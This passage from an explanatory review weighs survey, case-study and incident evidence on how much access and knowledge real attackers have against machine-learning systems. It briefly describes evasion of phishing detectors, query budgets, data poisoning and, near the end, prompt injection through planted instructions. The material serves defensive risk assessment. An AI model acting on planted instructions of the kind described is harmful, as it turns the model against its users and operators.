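Respondents most commonly let outsiders send queries and see the outputs but gave them no other access (32.8%). The next most common arrangement was no access at all (25.1%). Only 4.1% of respondents allowed the access that a white-box evasion attack needs, compared with 34.6% for a black-box attack. By contrast, a quarter of the studies of multimodal models that Jain and colleagues tabulated assumed white-box access.

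Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that published attacks need:

| Number of queries | Respondents who allow it | Black-box evasion papers that need it | Model-copying papers that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
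| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |

The attacks in most of the evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few systems have a query limit in that range. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against about 24% of the systems in the sample, and one that needs 50 would be possible against 29% to 44%. Sitawarin and colleagues' method used roughly 50 queries to identify a common preprocessor.

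Research on poisoning also tends to assume too much access to training data. Of 16 papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, 13 had the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the training data. Respondents usually took either none or a large share of their data from public sources, and at most about 11% took between 10% and 30%. Research has paid less attention to some weaker attackers, such as those who can send inputs but never see the outputs, which is the access that 7.4% of respondents' systems allowed.

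Access is different from knowledge. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) lists the two separately. An outsider may know that a company uses a certain public model but have no way to reach the company's system. A customer may query a model every day and know nothing about how it works.

The survey treated the model as a single item, so it can't show how often outsiders know one component. A developer who had fine-tuned a public backbone could truthfully answer that the model was inaccessible. Grosse and colleagues did ask how secret the input encoding was, which would have helped here, but the answers were too scattered to use.

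In the survey, respondents' knowledge of security did not correlate significantly with the access they gave outsiders. Business needs may matter more. In the games, defenders consider attackers when deciding what to reveal, but many real operators may not.

### Cheap attacks that need little knowledge

At a 2022 research seminar, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess", according to slides by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023). Their paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), which followed the seminar, argues that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, which seldom requires detailed knowledge of a model. Its authors include employees of Meta and two security companies, and its main evidence is three case studies.

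The first case study describes how Facebook stops spam. One layer of the system looks for automated activity, a second for fake or stolen accounts, and a third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content, using the kind of model that researchers usually attack. Spammers have to get past every layer, and when they fail they usually can't tell which one stopped them. The same input may also get different responses at different times. An attacker with white-box knowledge of the content model would therefore still not know how most of the system works, and would learn little by probing it. The case study doesn't report how much spam gets through.

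The second concerns a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and referred 9,174 uncertain cases to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues searched about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been designed to mislead the detector. All 100 seemed to rely on simple changes to a page's appearance, some of them decades old, that required no knowledge of the model's parameters.

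This sample leaves out the most successful attacks, because pages that the detector confidently accepted never reached the analysts. It is also small. Finding no pages made with detailed knowledge of the model among 100 would be consistent with a true share of up to about 3%, even if the reviewers could recognise every such page. They could not be sure of doing so, because a calculation and a lucky guess can produce similar pages. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker.

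The third case study is a 2021 competition to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them. Contestants couldn't see inside the detectors but received a score for each query. Four teams succeeded with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning pair relied on expert knowledge of how web pages work and made their last submission on day 42, while the third-placed contestant, working alone, had finished by day 12. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see what others did, so the dates are an inexact measure of effort, but they do show that the attack with the fewest queries doesn't necessarily take the least effort. Fenaux and Kerschbaum's four categories don't cover this kind of expertise, because it is knowledge of web pages rather than of the detectors.

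Practitioners often reason the same way when they set priorities. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why he should prioritise the kinds of attacks academics study when many attacks that were more common already got past detection. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that basic methods often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Microsoft's testers were professionals looking for weaknesses, so this is evidence about how much knowledge an attack needs rather than how much criminals have.

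*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detection systems, but its source is Apruzzese and colleagues, so it adds little to the evidence. Attackers may also tailor their attacks to a particular model without computing gradients. Nasr and colleagues, who studied Gmail's file-type classifier, point out that an attacker could search for a harmful change by trial and error.

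### Incident records and official lists

Public records contain few attacks of the kinds that researchers study. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, but Apruzzese and colleagues found only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) still found relatively few documented incidents in working systems, despite a large academic literature on the security of AI and AI agents.

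The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, the most detailed official catalogue. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report more than 20 new case studies and a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. The same project also made it easier to submit cases and moved the catalogue to monthly updates, so the growth doesn't necessarily mean that attacks have become more common.

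MITRE also investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act without continuous supervision. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team classified the incidents by attackers' aims and methods and looked for steps that attackers depend on. The investigation shows what the attackers did, but readers have to infer what the attackers knew beforehand.

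Other official lists do specify what an attacker needs, but they take this from research. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), by Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu of the Japan AI Safety Institute, lists the access needed for eleven types of attack, such as the ability to make many queries or see the model's internals. Its entries summarise published experiments. Using them as evidence about real attackers would be circular, because the question is whether those experiments make realistic assumptions.

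*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) describes the attacker's knowledge as a common basis for classifying attacks. Incident reports could state what the attacker knew, but inconsistent terms would make them hard to compare. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper whose "gray-box" attacker had the same knowledge as another's "white-box" attacker. They recommend stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component.

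They also recommend bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. These could provide better evidence, because the operator can ask the finder what they knew and how they learned it. But participants may have different skills and motives from criminals.

### What the evidence misses

An operator can report only the attacks it notices, and attacks based on detailed knowledge may be harder to notice. Suppose that 10% of attackers have such knowledge, and that operators detect and report 20% of simple attacks but only 5% of informed ones. Informed attackers would then account for 2.7% of the reports. Reports could instead overstate the share of informed attackers if operators thought unusual attacks more worth reporting than routine spam.

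Companies also choose what to disclose. MITRE's centre for research on cyber threats (MITRE CTID, 2024) launched a scheme for sharing AI incidents that removes sensitive details before distribution. This may encourage companies to take part, but the removed details could include those that reveal what the attacker knew.

Survey respondents know what access they meant to give, but they may not know about leaked documents, former employees or settings that an attacker has inferred from common practice. Grosse and colleagues therefore note that the real threat may be greater than they measured. They recruited respondents partly through personal contacts and online communities. They estimate a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is larger than the 4.1% they found open to white-box evasion.

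### Priors, payoffs and attackers who don't optimise

The survey measures how open systems are, not how much attackers know. If attackers seek out the most open systems, they will on average know more about their targets than the survey suggests. The evidence is therefore too weak to supply the common prior that Bayesian games assume, but it suggests that a realistic prior should put most of its weight on attackers with limited knowledge.

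Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers weigh costs against benefits, and that the contest is not zero-sum in economic terms. In the two-filter example, learning which filter is in use raises the spammer's success rate from 55% to 90%. If each delivered message earns $1, that knowledge is worth 35 cents to a spammer sending one message and $35,000 to one sending 100,000, assuming the filter doesn't change and the spammer can't see which messages arrive. Attackers may therefore choose not to learn about a target, but that could change if the target became more valuable or the information cheaper.

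Some attackers may not choose their method carefully, so a fixed defence can work better than choosing a filter by coin toss. If 80% of attackers use attack a out of habit and the rest pick the best reply, attacks succeed 34% of the time when the defender always runs filter B, compared with 55% under the coin toss.

Counting every attack equally can be misleading, though. Suppose each success by a careful attacker does ten times as much harm as a success by any other attacker. The average harm per attack is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.96 units if the defender always runs B, and 0.55 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 10) = 1.54 units if the defender tosses a coin. So the defender should randomise, even though only one attacker in five would exploit a fixed choice.

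This helps explain why practitioners and researchers disagree about Kerckhoffs's principle. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Relying on such defences is reasonable for a company that mainly faces many low-effort attacks, but much riskier where a single informed attacker could do serious damage.

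### Whether open models have made fuller knowledge common

Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues note in *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025) that usually only a developer's own staff know a model completely, but that openly available models are particularly exposed to white-box attacks. The number of systems affected depends on how many are built on such models. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from third parties and 24.3% used no third-party models.

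The 48.1% doesn't measure how many systems have a component that attackers know, because some of those models may have been private, and an attacker would still have to find out which one a system used. Fine-tuning also greatly weakened many of the attacks that Arakelyan and colleagues tested. The survey is more than three years old, and it excluded people who worked only with ready-made services such as ChatGPT. Its results are consistent with attackers often being able to obtain a close variant of one component but seldom knowing the whole system.

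Knowing the parameters may also matter less for attacks on language models. Kiribuchi and colleagues cite 13 papers on prompt injection and classify only one as requiring access to the model's internals. The attacks in most of the others required only the ability to send the model text, and those in two relied on planting instructions in material that a user or the system would consult.
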